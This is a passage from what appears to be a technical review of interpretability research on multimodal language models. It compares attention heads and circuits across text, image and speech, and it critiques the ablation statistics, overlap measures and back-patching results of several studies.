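| Distance, projector only | 0.95 | 1.47 | 1.82 | 2.15 |
| Distance, with encoder | 0.91 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.45 |

In their text, including the paragraph that introduces this table, Huang and colleagues instead report a CKA of 0.10 and a distance of 1.95 for the encoder at 512 dimensions. The encoder shortens the distance in both versions, but the reduction could be either 0.70 or 0.20.

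The distance is also hard to interpret. M1 prototypes have a length of about 1, and two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so an average distance of 2.15 means the projected M2 vectors are longer. Since RMSNorm removes most differences in length, part of the apparent misalignment may have no effect on the circuit. CKA ignores overall scale, but it changes by only a few hundredths when the encoder is added. A baseline from randomly paired vectors would help show whether that change matters.

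Training the encoder to classify M2 items also makes different classes easier to distinguish, and this may explain more of the encoder's benefit than better alignment does. An induction head that compares M2 items with one another needs this separation between classes, whether or not the items resemble anything in M1. Rotating the projected M2 vectors while keeping the decoder frozen would separate the two explanations, because rotation preserves all distances between M2 items but destroys their alignment with M1. If accuracy collapsed, the circuit would depend on M1's directions.

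Experiments with real images support at least the importance of distinguishable classes. Huang and colleagues used handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset as M2 and kept the artificial vectors as M1. They trained encoders of varying quality by changing the noise, sample size, class skew and regularisation. The encoder's accuracy in classifying characters strongly predicted the finished model's ICL accuracy, but the encoder's size made no clear difference. With a frozen decoder, the gains from a better encoder eventually levelled off. Training the decoder as well brought further gains, so adapting the decoder can still help even when the encoder is good.

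The data asymmetry also appeared with Omniglot, where 256 M2 classes were again enough for high ICL accuracy. The test on Mini-ImageNet photographs is much less convincing. Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder, trained only the projector, and used 16 to 64 classes. They call the accuracy of about 0.58 with 16 classes at $B=4$ non-trivial ICL, but guessing between the two labels in the prompt gives about 0.5, so the model achieved at most a sixth of the possible improvement over guessing. More classes and higher burstiness raised accuracy, as in the other experiments, but the 16-class result does not show that so few classes are enough.

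In a full-size model, the backbone's layers can bring image tokens closer to text tokens, so the projector does not have to complete the alignment. Serra and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between image and text tokens in LLaVA-OneVision was only about 0.2 in the first layers and rose to 0.5 in later ones. Clusters that initially contained almost only one modality also became mixed. A two-layer decoder can do very little of this alignment, so Huang and colleagues' results may overstate how much the projector must do. For a deep model, the similarity at the layer where a head compares two items is more informative than the similarity right after the projector.

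### Model size and position encoding

Huang and colleagues found that, on M1 alone, adding layers or heads favoured memorisation, so larger decoders needed more diverse data to reach an ICL accuracy of 0.95. They summarise diversity as $K\sqrt{B}$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The required diversity grew faster with heads than with layers, perhaps because extra heads provide more separate places to store labels. In the second stage, however, larger decoders needed *less* diverse M2 data. The proposed reason is that the circuit already exists, so the decoder can use its extra capacity to connect M2 to it.

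The second setting adds both another modality and a pretrained decoder. Training decoders of several sizes jointly from scratch would show which change matters. If larger ones again needed more diverse data, the earlier M1 training would explain the benefit of size. Measuring diversity by $K\sqrt{B}$ alone is also too crude for joint training. With 16,384 M2 classes at $B=2$, $K\sqrt{B}$ is about 23,200 and ICL accuracy averages 0.56. With 8,192 classes at $B=4$, $K\sqrt{B}$ falls to 16,384 but accuracy averages 0.92, so burstiness evidently matters more in joint training than its square root implies.

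Rotary position encoding raises the diversity required in both stages. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. In the standard version, the fastest pair of dimensions rotates by one radian per token. If a head uses this pair to attend one token back, the score at distance $r$ is proportional to $\cos(r-1)$. The cosine is 1 for the preceding token and 0.54 for the one before it, but also 0.96 for the token seven places back. The head has to combine several pairs that rotate at different speeds to suppress such false peaks. With absolute encodings, it can learn directly which position precedes which.

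This would explain why the previous-token pattern is blurrier with rotary encoding. ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, performed about as badly as rotary encoding, and a hybrid of absolute and rotary encoding performed between those two. Longer prompts reduced accuracy with all four encodings. But with diverse data and only eight examples, all four could reach nearly perfect accuracy in the one-modality setting, so rotary encoding makes the circuit harder to learn but not impossible.

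Huang and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from two full-size model families on VL-ICL, a benchmark of tasks with multimodal examples in the prompt. The table shows the larger model's accuracy gain over the smaller one in percentage points, sorted from the largest IDEFICS gain to the smallest.

| Task | Gain for IDEFICS, 9B to 80B | Gain for Qwen2.5-VL, 3B to 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching-MI | 28.30 | 4.50 |
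| Operator induction, interleaved | 21.67 | 1.35 |
| Operator induction | 7.23 | 0.15 |
| Open-MI | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| CLEVR | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| TextOCR | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The larger model scores higher on every task, by an average of 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 10.5 for IDEFICS. But Matching-MI and interleaved operator induction account for 79% of the IDEFICS gain. Without them, the average gain is 3.3 points. The smaller IDEFICS model scored exactly zero on Matching-MI, which suggests that it failed to answer in the expected form. If so, the score is weak evidence of how well it can match examples.

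A larger model may also know more, or be better at recognising images or following instructions. Subtracting each model's score without examples, as in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, would remove some of these advantages. The prediction was that size helps with two modalities but not with one, so testing it requires the same tasks in text, on models whose text training used equally diverse data.

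## Which attention heads full-size models inherit from language training

Developers often publish the text backbone of a multimodal model separately, so researchers can run both models and check whether the same attention heads do the same job. So far they have looked mainly at induction heads and at retrieval heads, which attend from a question to the evidence for its answer in a long context. Most of the top-ranked heads are in the same places before and after training on images. It is less clear how much that training changes the heads.

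### Induction heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B

In their small model, Huang and colleagues found a stable previous-token head and an induction head that sharpened when they added a second modality. They looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using the Open-MI task from the VL-ICL benchmark. The prompt shows pictures with made-up names, and the model must choose the right name for a new picture. To test the text backbone, Qwen2.5-3B, they replaced each example picture with the ordinary name of the object in it.

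Four of the multimodal model's top five previous-token heads are in the backbone's top ten, compared with an average of 0.09 expected by chance. Three of those four, in layers 1, 19 and 31, are also in the backbone's top five. This agreement is more convincing because most positions are image patches in one set of prompts and words in the other, so a head that ranks high in both must attend to the previous position for both kinds of token.

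But a head can rank high without being part of the induction circuit. A previous-token head can pass information only to induction heads in later layers, so in this 36-layer model, the head in layer 31 could reach induction heads in at most five layers.

The evidence for induction heads is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues report in their main text that seven of the top ten previous-token and induction heads are in the backbone's top 20, but in the appendix they give this figure for previous-token heads alone. A separate figure for induction heads would be more useful, since these are the heads that training is supposed to refine.

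They then removed the top heads and tested the model on 50 new questions. Guessing between the two names in the prompt gives 0.50.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | – |
| Top five previous-token heads | 0.65 | 38% |
| Top five induction heads | 0.58 | 67% |
| Both groups | 0.56 | 75% |

These are large effects for at most ten of 576 heads, but they rest on very few answers. Removing the induction heads reduced the number of correct answers by eight. If it made eight right answers wrong and corrected none, chance is an unlikely explanation ($p = 0.008$). If it made twelve wrong and corrected four, $p$ rises to 0.08. Removing the previous-token heads reduced the number by only four or five, which would miss the usual 5% level even if it corrected no wrong answers. (No whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 0.65, so that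 figure comes from a different number of questions, several runs or a mistake.) The two knockouts differ by three or four answers, too few to support Huang and colleagues' claim that the induction heads dominate. Without a random-head control, it's also unclear how much removing any five heads would lower accuracy.

The model's baseline accuracy is uncertain too. In the comparison of model sizes, the intact Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 58.75% on Open-MI, about the same as it scored in the ablation experiment without its top induction heads. The number of examples in the prompt may explain the difference between the two baselines.

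Unlike the small two-layer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept copying from the prompt without its top induction heads. Its accuracy was still 0.56 with ten heads knocked out, so at least 56% of its answers were names from the prompt. If nearly all its answers were names from the prompt, the knockout mainly damaged matching. Huang and colleagues measured context-label accuracy (CLA) during fine-tuning but don't report it for the knockouts.

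### Fine-tuning the same model

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100 Open-MI examples for 500 steps to see how the heads change. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them, here the attention matrices. Every 25 steps, they measured the top five heads of each kind on 16 other examples. IndStrength rose together with accuracy, the share of examples where the model picked the right name, while PHStrength stayed nearly flat. CLA was 1.0 throughout, meaning the model always picked a name from the prompt.

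In one respect this is better evidence of refinement than the curves from the small model, where a better projector alone could have raised IndStrength. Here the projector did not change, so the improvement came from the attention layers, though not necessarily from the induction heads. If earlier heads learn to pass on more useful information about the pictures, the induction heads' attention will sharpen even if their own weights stay the same.

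The experiment is small, with only 16 evaluation examples, so each is worth 6.25 percentage points. More importantly, fine-tuning began from a model that had already learned from images. The experiment therefore shows how fine-tuning on a naming task affects the heads, which may differ from what happened when Qwen's developers first added images. Huang and colleagues also tracked only heads they had chosen in advance, so they would have missed a new induction head elsewhere in the model. Ranking all 576 heads again after fine-tuning would show whether any had formed.

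### Retrieval heads before and after training on images

Li and colleagues ranked the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, and those of its text backbone Qwen3-8B, on 128 text questions. Of the multimodal model's top 58 heads (5%), 46 were also in the backbone's top 58, compared with about three expected by chance.

The other twelve heads entered the top set between the two models. Some turnover is noise, since this model's top 58 heads differed by about three between separate samples of a text-retrieval task. Twelve is clearly more than that, although that check used different questions. The twelve heads' ranks in the backbone would show whether they are new retrieval heads. If they were just below the cutoff, training only moved them up slightly, but if they ranked 600th, they have taken on a new role.

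These results come only from text questions, so they show that text retrieval survived training on images, but not that the model uses the same heads to retrieve images. To test this, Li and colleagues compared the top 5% of heads for different kinds of evidence within each multimodal model. Text and image retrieval shared an average of 51% of their top heads across six models and five prompt lengths, with a range from 18% to 64%.

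That comparison changes the task as well as the modality, so some heads may differ because of the task. In text retrieval, the model has to find a sentence such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse" and answer a question about it. In image retrieval, it has to find a small picture inside a larger one and match it to one of several candidate pictures.

In a third condition, which isolates the input format better, Li and colleagues turned the same sentences into images and asked the same questions. The top heads for this rendered text overlapped 79% with those for ordinary text, with a range of 50% to 92%. So the model finds writing in a picture largely with heads that it also uses for text. Pictures of writing are the most likely to produce text-like vectors, so 79% may be too high for photographs. The 51% figure may be too low because the tasks differ.

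Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how many image-retrieval heads the backbone already used for text. If the 51% average holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, about 30 of its top 58 image heads are also top text heads. At most twelve of those 30 were not top text heads in the backbone, so at least 18 were. The maximum is 42, which would require all 30 to have been top text heads in the backbone and the twelve heads that dropped out of the text set to be top image heads now. These bounds treat the two sets of text questions as interchangeable, which is only approximately true. Even with that assumption, the share of image heads that were already top text heads could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. Ranking Qwen3-VL-8B's image heads directly against the backbone's text heads would give the actual number.

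### What happens without the retrieval heads

The multimodal models depend on these heads well beyond the artificial tasks on which Li and colleagues found them. They combined the top sets from four retrieval tasks and removed the heads from Qwen3-VL-8B while it answered questions about long documents:

| Benchmark | Intact | Random heads removed | Retrieval heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2% | 32.2% | 5.7% |
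| SlideVQA | 71.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |

Removing the retrieval heads lowered accuracy on four image-reasoning benchmarks by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 points when it reasoned step by step. In one case, the model replied that a thermodynamics problem did not contain enough information, although the diagram was in the prompt. Li and colleagues mention two possible reasons why accuracy fell more with longer answers. The model may have to return to the image repeatedly, or errors may accumulate while the heads are missing.

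The random control heads in the document tests don't come from the same layers as the retrieval heads. In the earlier image-retrieval test, the choice of layers accounted for more than half of the damage, so the effect specific to the retrieval heads is probably smaller than the table suggests. The document tests also combine four sets of top heads, so we can't tell from them whether text heads or image heads matter more.

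Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows why partial overlap is hard to interpret. Removing the image-retrieval heads found at 8,000 tokens reduced image retrieval to zero in prompts of over 100,000 tokens, and removing those found at 128,000 tokens reduced it to zero in short prompts, although the two sets share only 60% of their heads. The shared heads may perform most of the retrieval, or each set may contain enough important heads that removing it breaks retrieval. Either could also be true of the 51% overlap between text and image heads. Removing the text heads during image retrieval and the image heads during text retrieval, with layer-matched controls, would test this, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

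### Gemma 3 and its chance level

In Gemma3-12B, 34 of the top 39 text-retrieval heads are the same before and after instruction tuning. The model already accepts images before instruction tuning, so this comparison tests the effect of instruction tuning rather than of adding a modality. Li and colleagues nevertheless present it, along with the Qwen3 result, as evidence that multimodal models inherit their retrieval heads.

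The chance level is also much higher than for Qwen3. Gemma3-12B has 48 layers with 16 heads each, or 768 heads, and 39 is 5% of that total. But only heads with global attention were eligible, and only every sixth layer has them, which leaves 128. Two random sets of 39 from 128 heads would share

$$\frac{39 \times 39}{128} \approx 12$$

on average. An overlap of 34 is still far too large to be chance. But the raw figures, 87% for Gemma and 79% for Qwen3-VL-8B, exaggerate the difference between the models. After rescaling so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, they are 0.82 and 0.78.

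The average overlaps between modalities also need this correction because two of the six models are Gemma models. In Gemma3-12B, two sets of top heads chosen at random would share about 30% of their heads, compared with 5% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Heads that write what they find

These rankings measure where a head attends, but not what it outputs. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. Its prompts contain five or six photographs among unrelated passages, followed by a question about the one that shows, say, a zebra. At the last mention of "zebra", a *pointer* head puts most attention on the right photograph. To find *writer* heads, Park and colleagues trained a small network on each head's output to pick the right photograph from 1,200 candidates.

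In four models built on Qwen3 backbones, 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointer heads were also among the top 100 writer heads. About nine would be expected by chance, so the two abilities are associated, but loosely. Among heads that pointed about equally well, the trained networks' success varied about fourfold between the weaker and stronger writers.

Park and colleagues then set heads to zero while the models answered questions such as whether there is a bottle in the picture that contains a sofa. Removing heads that both point and write lowered accuracy most consistently. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on prompts with up to ten pictures, removing five of these heads lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points more than removing five random heads. Removing five heads that only point, or five that only write, made a difference of less than 2 points.

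Pointing alone also matters, though. When Park and colleagues removed sets of 30 heads from the same model, with two pictures in the prompt, removing pointer-only heads lowered the score by 13 points more than removing random heads did. The corresponding figure was 21 points for heads that do both and 2 for writer-only heads. In InternVL3.5-8B, removing large sets of pointer-only heads sometimes did at least as much damage as removing sets of heads that do both. The writer-only category is perhaps the least informative, because a network trained to read a head's output can extract information that the model itself never uses.

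The evidence from Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL doesn't show whether heads keep the same outputs after multimodal training, because both rankings compare only attention patterns. A head could keep its rank even if training on images changed its output completely. Running the writer test on matched text prompts in the backbone and the multimodal model would detect such a change.

### The same heads in models from different developers

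Park and colleagues' results also contain indirect evidence that these heads come from language training. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both use Qwen3-8B as their backbone, and 86 of their top 100 pointer heads are in the same positions. The top three are all either head 10 in layer 21 or one of its neighbours in that layer. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) studies the same pair because the models differ in image encoder, projector and instruction tuning. Given those differences, the models' top heads should be in different positions if image training decided which heads find pictures.

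Part of this agreement comes from depth, since between 71 and 82 of the top 100 pointer heads in each model are in layers 18 to 27. Two random sets with this concentration would share about 19 heads, more than the nine expected without it but far fewer than the observed 86. Something the two models share must determine which heads act as pointers, and the backbone is the obvious candidate.

But the match is almost as good between models with different backbones. The 4B and 8B models share 75 to 85 of their top 100 pointer heads. The heads in a layer have no natural order, so if two networks train independently from different random starting weights, head 10 would do the same job in both only by chance. The two Qwen3 backbones therefore probably share an origin, such as related starting weights. If so, the agreement still suggests a source that predates the image training, but matching positions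 cannot show that a head learned its job in one particular backbone.

Nor do they show what the job was before images arrived. A backbone might contain heads that are easy to turn into picture finders but did nothing similar on text. Park and colleagues did not test the text-only backbones, but they did compare the image ranking in Qwen3-VL-8B with a ranking on a text task, in which the model had to find a number in a long prompt:

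| Head | Rank for images | Rank for text |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 10 | 1 | 118 |
| Layer 21, head 8 | 2 | 67 |
| Layer 21, head 11 | 3 | 66 |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Layer 29, head 9 | 137 | 1 |
| Layer 29, head 11 | 221 | 2 |

They label the first three heads image-specific and the last two text-specific, while calling the comparison only suggestive. "Specific" seems too strong, because even rank 118 is close to the top tenth of the 1,152 heads. With the cutoff of 58 used in Li and colleagues' overlap figures, the second and third image heads would count as unshared, although they fall only nine and eight places outside the text set.

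The measurements also come from different points in the prompt. Park and colleagues scored heads on images at the point where the question mentions the object, and on text at the point where the model is about to answer. A head that finds the evidence early and another that copies it at the end would look like an image head and a text head, even if each head did the same job for both modalities.

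### Induction heads in a speech model

The speech model SpiritLM provides a test without a projector. Its developers built it by further training the text model Llama-2-7B on mixed sequences of text and speech. An encoder turns the audio into discrete tokens, which the model handles the same way it handles words. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) gave SpiritLM one to five written sentences with recordings, followed by a new sentence to read aloud. One example improved its performance, and a second improved it further.

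Induction heads attend from a repeated token to whatever followed its earlier occurrence. Each head's attention of this kind was averaged separately for speech and text, and the top 50 heads were selected for each modality. The two sets shared 25 heads. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share two or three on average.

They then set each group's output to zero:

| Heads removed | Number | Effect on reading aloud |
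|---|---|---|
| Top speech heads | 50 | Large drop |
| Top text heads | 50 | Large drop |
| Heads only in the speech set | 25 | Similarly large drop |
| Heads only in the text set | 25 | Smaller drop |
| Heads that attend most to random earlier tokens | 50 | Slight improvement |
| Random other heads | 50 | Small drop |

The last two rows are useful controls because they show that the model can lose 50 heads without much harm. However, the heads removed in these controls weren't matched by layer to the induction heads.

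Removing the 25 speech-only heads does about as much damage as removing all 50 top speech heads. This doesn't establish that the shared heads are unimportant, because removing the speech-only heads may already eliminate nearly all the benefit of the examples. For text, removing the shared heads along with the text-only heads does clearly more damage than removing the text-only heads alone, which suggests that the shared heads do contribute. Pouw and colleagues did not remove the 25 shared heads by themselves, which would be the most direct test of whether one set of heads serves both modalities.

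The text-only heads may also have a smaller effect because of the task. The model answers in speech tokens, so it has to match speech tokens while answering. A task with spoken input and written output might reverse the result. If it did, the groups would differ by their role in the task at least as much as by modality.

It's also unclear what these heads copy. In the basic version of the task, the examples and the new sentence share no words, so an induction head cannot find the answer's words in the examples. The head might instead help the model recognise that it should read the text aloud, or copy short sounds that recur in different words. A speech token covers only a fraction of a syllable, so the same token can appear in many unrelated places. A match on one token therefore means less than a match on a written word, and Pouw and colleagues suggest measuring matches over longer spans.

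Doubling the speed of the examples made performance worse, while halving it did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. Slower speech contains more repeated tokens, and the top speech heads put more total attention on the continuations of those tokens. This fits with induction heads using the repetitions, but slower speech also gives the model more tokens overall, which could help in other ways.

Pouw and colleagues also tested the original Llama-2-7B on random sequences, each repeated four times. Its heads generally had higher induction scores than SpiritLM's, even on text. They treat this result as preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the same heads score highest in both models. But it suggests that training on speech weakened the induction circuit for text while speech processing came to depend on it.

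### Inheritance and refinement

In all the comparisons, attention heads largely keep their roles after training on another modality. About four fifths of the top heads stay at or near the top in both Qwen comparisons, although one covers previous-token heads and the other text-retrieval heads. Within finished models, text shares roughly half of its top heads with images in one study and with speech in another. The two studies define top heads differently, so the similar numbers are probably a coincidence, but both are far above chance. Nikankin and colleagues found much less overlap between whole circuits, which also include MLP neurons.

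Only two of the experiments measure a change in the strength of induction heads, with opposite results. IndStrength rises when Qwen2.5-VL-3B is trained to name pictures, while induction scores on text are lower in SpiritLM than in its backbone. Both changes could be refinement, since refining a head need not improve it for every modality. A head that has to match both speech and text may become less exact on text. But SpiritLM's training data also changed, and further training on text alone might have lowered the scores too.

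In the Qwen3 comparison, the twelve heads that entered the top set may also have been refined, but a ranking is not enough to show this. If every retrieval head became twice as strong, the top 58 would stay the same. Comparing the heads' scores on identical text prompts would show such a change, provided that the two models differ only in their training on images. That condition is hard to meet with published models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the text model Huang and colleagues compared it with were both instruction-tuned, and differences in that tuning alone may have changed some heads.

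A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a backbone on text and images, and another on extra text as the control. Checkpoints saved during training would also show whether the heads that find images first retrieved text, and whether they got worse at retrieving text as they learned to find images.

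## Text and image circuits for the same task

A model needs more than attention heads to solve a task, and a head that finds evidence in both text and images may pass it to different neurons in each case. Nikankin and colleagues therefore compared whole circuits, including neurons, for text and image versions of the same tasks. The two circuits shared few components, which seems to conflict with the head rankings. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted and compared different things.

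### Five tasks in two forms

The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Each task came in a text form and an image form, with the same question for both:

| Task | Text form | Image form | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of objects | How many are there of one kind? |
| Arithmetic | A calculation such as 56 + 14 | The calculation in black on white | What is the result? |
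| Colour ordering | A sentence that lists the colours of four objects in a row | A rendered scene with four coloured objects | What colour is, say, the third from the left? |
| Factual recall | The name of an athlete, musician or landmark | A photograph | Which sport, instrument or country? |
| Sentiment | A short description of a scene | A generated picture of the scene | Is it happy, sad or neutral? |

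The models were more accurate on text than on images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Gemma, for example, got 76% of the colour-ordering questions right in text but 46% with images. The two exceptions were counting and colour ordering in Pixtral, which scored 66% when it counted objects in pictures and 49% when it counted words.

Nikankin and colleagues used three quarters of the prompts to score the components and the rest to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. For counting in Qwen2-VL, the text circuit contained 5% of the components and the image circuit contained 8%. In Gemma, they contained 5% and 20%.

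### Counting, from the data to the answer

One text prompt for the counting task contains the list "book tree book cup cup ball tree" and a question about how many times "tree" occurs. The table uses this task to show the data, query and answer parts of the circuits. Its overlap figures are averages over all models and tasks.

| Part | In the counting task | Normalised overlap | Effect of swapping the text and image parts |
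|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The words in the list, or the image patches | Close to 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Query | "How many ..." | 12% | Little effect |
| Answer | The last token | 38% | Little effect |

The overall average is 18%. If two circuits are the same size and chance overlap is negligible, an IoU of 12% means that each shares 21% of its components with the other, and an IoU of 38% means that each shares 55%.

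In the data part, the model has to identify the objects. The embedding of the token "tree" already identifies the word, but a tree in a picture covers many patches that the model has to combine. The text circuit's components can't do this. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the image circuit's data components with them, the circuit worked no better than with random ones. The overlap between the two circuits' data components is near zero even for arithmetic, where the picture shows the same characters as the text.

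The 12% overlap in the query part is surprising because the model processes almost the same words there in both versions. But swapping the query components between the text and image circuits reduces performance only slightly. The same is true at the last token, where the model turns the count into a number. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components do the same job in these positions, which implies redundancy. This is plausible, but if the model has so many duplicate components, two circuits for the text version might also differ from each other.

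### Late alignment

Because the other parts were interchangeable, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of the accuracy gap in the data part. At each layer, they found the token in the matching text prompt with the highest cosine similarity to each image token, then averaged these similarities. The average rose gradually with depth, although in Gemma it was already high through most of the model. The rise could also occur because vectors in later layers become more alike in general, so a baseline of images paired with unrelated text would make the result easier to interpret.

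They suggest that image tokens become text-like too late. By then, the question tokens have collected information from them, so later improvements in the image tokens can't affect the answer much.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the successful swap of the query parts. If image tokens are still unlike text when the question tokens collect information from them, the text circuit's query components should work poorly on images. However, cosine similarity compares whole vectors, while each head uses only a small subspace. An image token could carry "tree" in a form that those heads can use even if the rest of its vector looks nothing like text. The query components may also mainly process the question itself and use little information from the image.

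### Back-patching

If late alignment is the problem, making the later representations available earlier should help. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on an image prompt and saved the image tokens' activations from a late layer. They then ran the same prompt again and inserted the saved activations into an earlier layer. This procedure, called back-patching, requires no training.

Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. The gains were uneven: sentiment in Pixtral improved by 17.8 points, about a quarter of the total gain across all models and tasks. Counting improved by about 4.2 points in Qwen2-VL, which closed half of its gap, but by only 1.3 in Pixtral and 2.9 in Gemma. Colour ordering in Gemma improved by 1.5 points, from a gap of 30.

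These gains are probably too high because of how Nikankin and colleagues chose the layers. They tried many pairs of source and destination layers, each with windows of one, three or five layers, and reported the best result for each model and task. They do not describe using a separate set of prompts to choose the layers. In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, the range they describe allows nearly 600 settings. The search was probably wider, because some of the winning pairs, such as layer 11 to layer 7 for arithmetic in Qwen2-VL, are outside that range.

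Suppose back-patching had no real benefit but changed 5% of the answers on the 383 counting images, for better as often as for worse. The net change in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The best of 50 independent settings would then show a gain of about 2.6 points on average, which is similar to the gains on counting.

Selection is unlikely to explain all of the gains, though. Back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 prompts from VQAv2, a standard benchmark of questions about photographs. Under the same assumptions, the best of 50 settings with no real effect would appear to gain only about 0.9 points on a set of that size.

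Back-patching also sends the image tokens through some layers twice, so the extra computation might help by itself. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, and the gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation only weakly. Text accuracy was already above 97% in five of the fifteen combinations, which left little room for improvement. Early layers normally receive ordinary word embeddings, so replacing these with late activations could offset any benefit from the extra computation. Further rounds of back-patching on images nearly always lowered accuracy, so more computation does not keep helping.

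*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) later tested back-patching on speech. Cho, Yoo and colleagues gave audio models a recording and a written sentence that contradicted each other, then measured how often the answer followed the recording. They chose the layers for back-patching on 50 examples per task and language and tested them on 100 others. Back-patching the audio tokens raised the share of answers that followed the recording by 16 points in Qwen2-Audio and 7 points in Ultravox. With natural instead of synthetic speech, the gains were 13 and 2 points. Back-patching can therefore work on new examples, but following a recording over conflicting text is different from answering more questions about pictures correctly.

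### How much two text circuits differ

The 12% overlap at the query would indicate a large difference between the modalities if circuits from two samples of text prompts overlapped by 60%, but not if they overlapped by 15%. Nobody appears to have measured this baseline for Nikankin and colleagues' circuits, but several studies of text models report that circuits vary a lot. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same text task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject matter. The top 5% of connections between components had a mean IoU of 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task and model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), 27% to 79% of connections appeared in only one or two of three circuits extracted under the same condition. Circuits with an IoU as low as 0.37 still produced equivalent outputs.

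Rephrasing can have an even larger effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted circuits from GPT-2 small for individual prompts that test subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The text and image prompts in Nikankin and colleagues' tasks also differ in layout, so some of the difference between their circuits may come from layout rather than modality.

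The circuit found for a task also depends on the method for scoring components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two methods to the same text tasks, one of them closely related to Nikankin and colleagues' method. The two methods' circuits had an IoU of 0.23 when the components were heads and whole MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were neurons. Changing the method can therefore change the circuit for a text task roughly as much as switching from text to images does under a single method.

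None of these figures is a direct baseline for 18%, because the models and components differ. Nikankin and colleagues also averaged component scores over many prompts, which should make their circuits more stable than single-prompt circuits. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits become steadily more stable as the number of examples grows. But for counting in Qwen2-VL, the text circuit is based on about 1,140 prompts and the image circuit on only about 290, so the image circuit is probably less stable.

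*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) recommends repeating circuit discovery on many resampled sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary. Doing this for the text-image comparison would show how much of the difference between the text and image circuits comes from sampling. Comparing circuits from two text layouts would show how much comes from wording.

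Sampling noise can't easily explain the result for the data part. The method selected different components for text and images there, and the failed swap shows that these components also differ in what they can do.

### Why head rankings overlap more

Li and colleagues found that text and image retrieval share 51% of their top heads on average. Because the two sets are the same size, this corresponds to an IoU of about 0.34. In Nikankin and colleagues' circuits, the IoU is much lower for the query part (0.12) and slightly higher for the answer part (0.38). Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears when both overlaps are measured as IoU.

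The choice of component explains some of the remaining differences. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured how much of each circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the prompts. The median was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Circuits made of neurons can vary in many more ways, even within one modality. With coarser components, even circuits for two different text tasks had an IoU of 0.56, so a high overlap between heads may reflect general-purpose components that take part in almost every task.

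Counting each position separately also lowers the overlap. A head that matters at "many" in the text version and at "tree" in the image version adds nothing to Nikankin and colleagues' figure, but a head ranking would count it as shared. They also report only the average for heads and neurons combined, so it's unclear whether the heads alone overlap as much as in the rankings. Separate figures for heads and neurons, with and without positions, would show whether they do.

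The selection methods also differ. Li and colleagues rank heads by attention, while Nikankin and colleagues rank components by their estimated effect on the answer. Unequal circuit sizes further limit the overlap. In Gemma's counting task, if the circuit sizes of 5% and 20% held in every part of the prompt, the IoU could be at most about 0.25.

These differences in method explain only part of the variation in results. Cho and colleagues studied text and speech with nearly the same method as Nikankin and colleagues, including neurons, positions and the 80% threshold, but found much higher overlap. The table shows the main results on the IoU scale. Only the results from these two studies are corrected for chance.

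| Comparison | Components | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images, same task (Nikankin and colleagues) | Heads and neurons at each position | 0.12 at the query, 0.38 at the answer |
| Text and speech, same task (Cho and colleagues) | Heads and neurons at each position | 0.54–0.68 at the query, 0.66–0.89 at the answer |
| Text and image retrieval (Li and colleagues) | Heads | About 0.34 |
| Variants of one text task (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*) | Connections | 0.30–0.66 |
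| One text task, two scoring methods (Li and Subramani) | Neurons | 0.16 |
| Two text tasks, one scoring method (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 |

The tasks probably account for much of the difference between speech and images. Cho and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to read out the same kind of sentences that they used as text, so both versions contained words. The model answered every question by choosing between two options, "A" or "B", so it had to do much the same thing at the last token each time. The circuits were also the same size for both modalities, with 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

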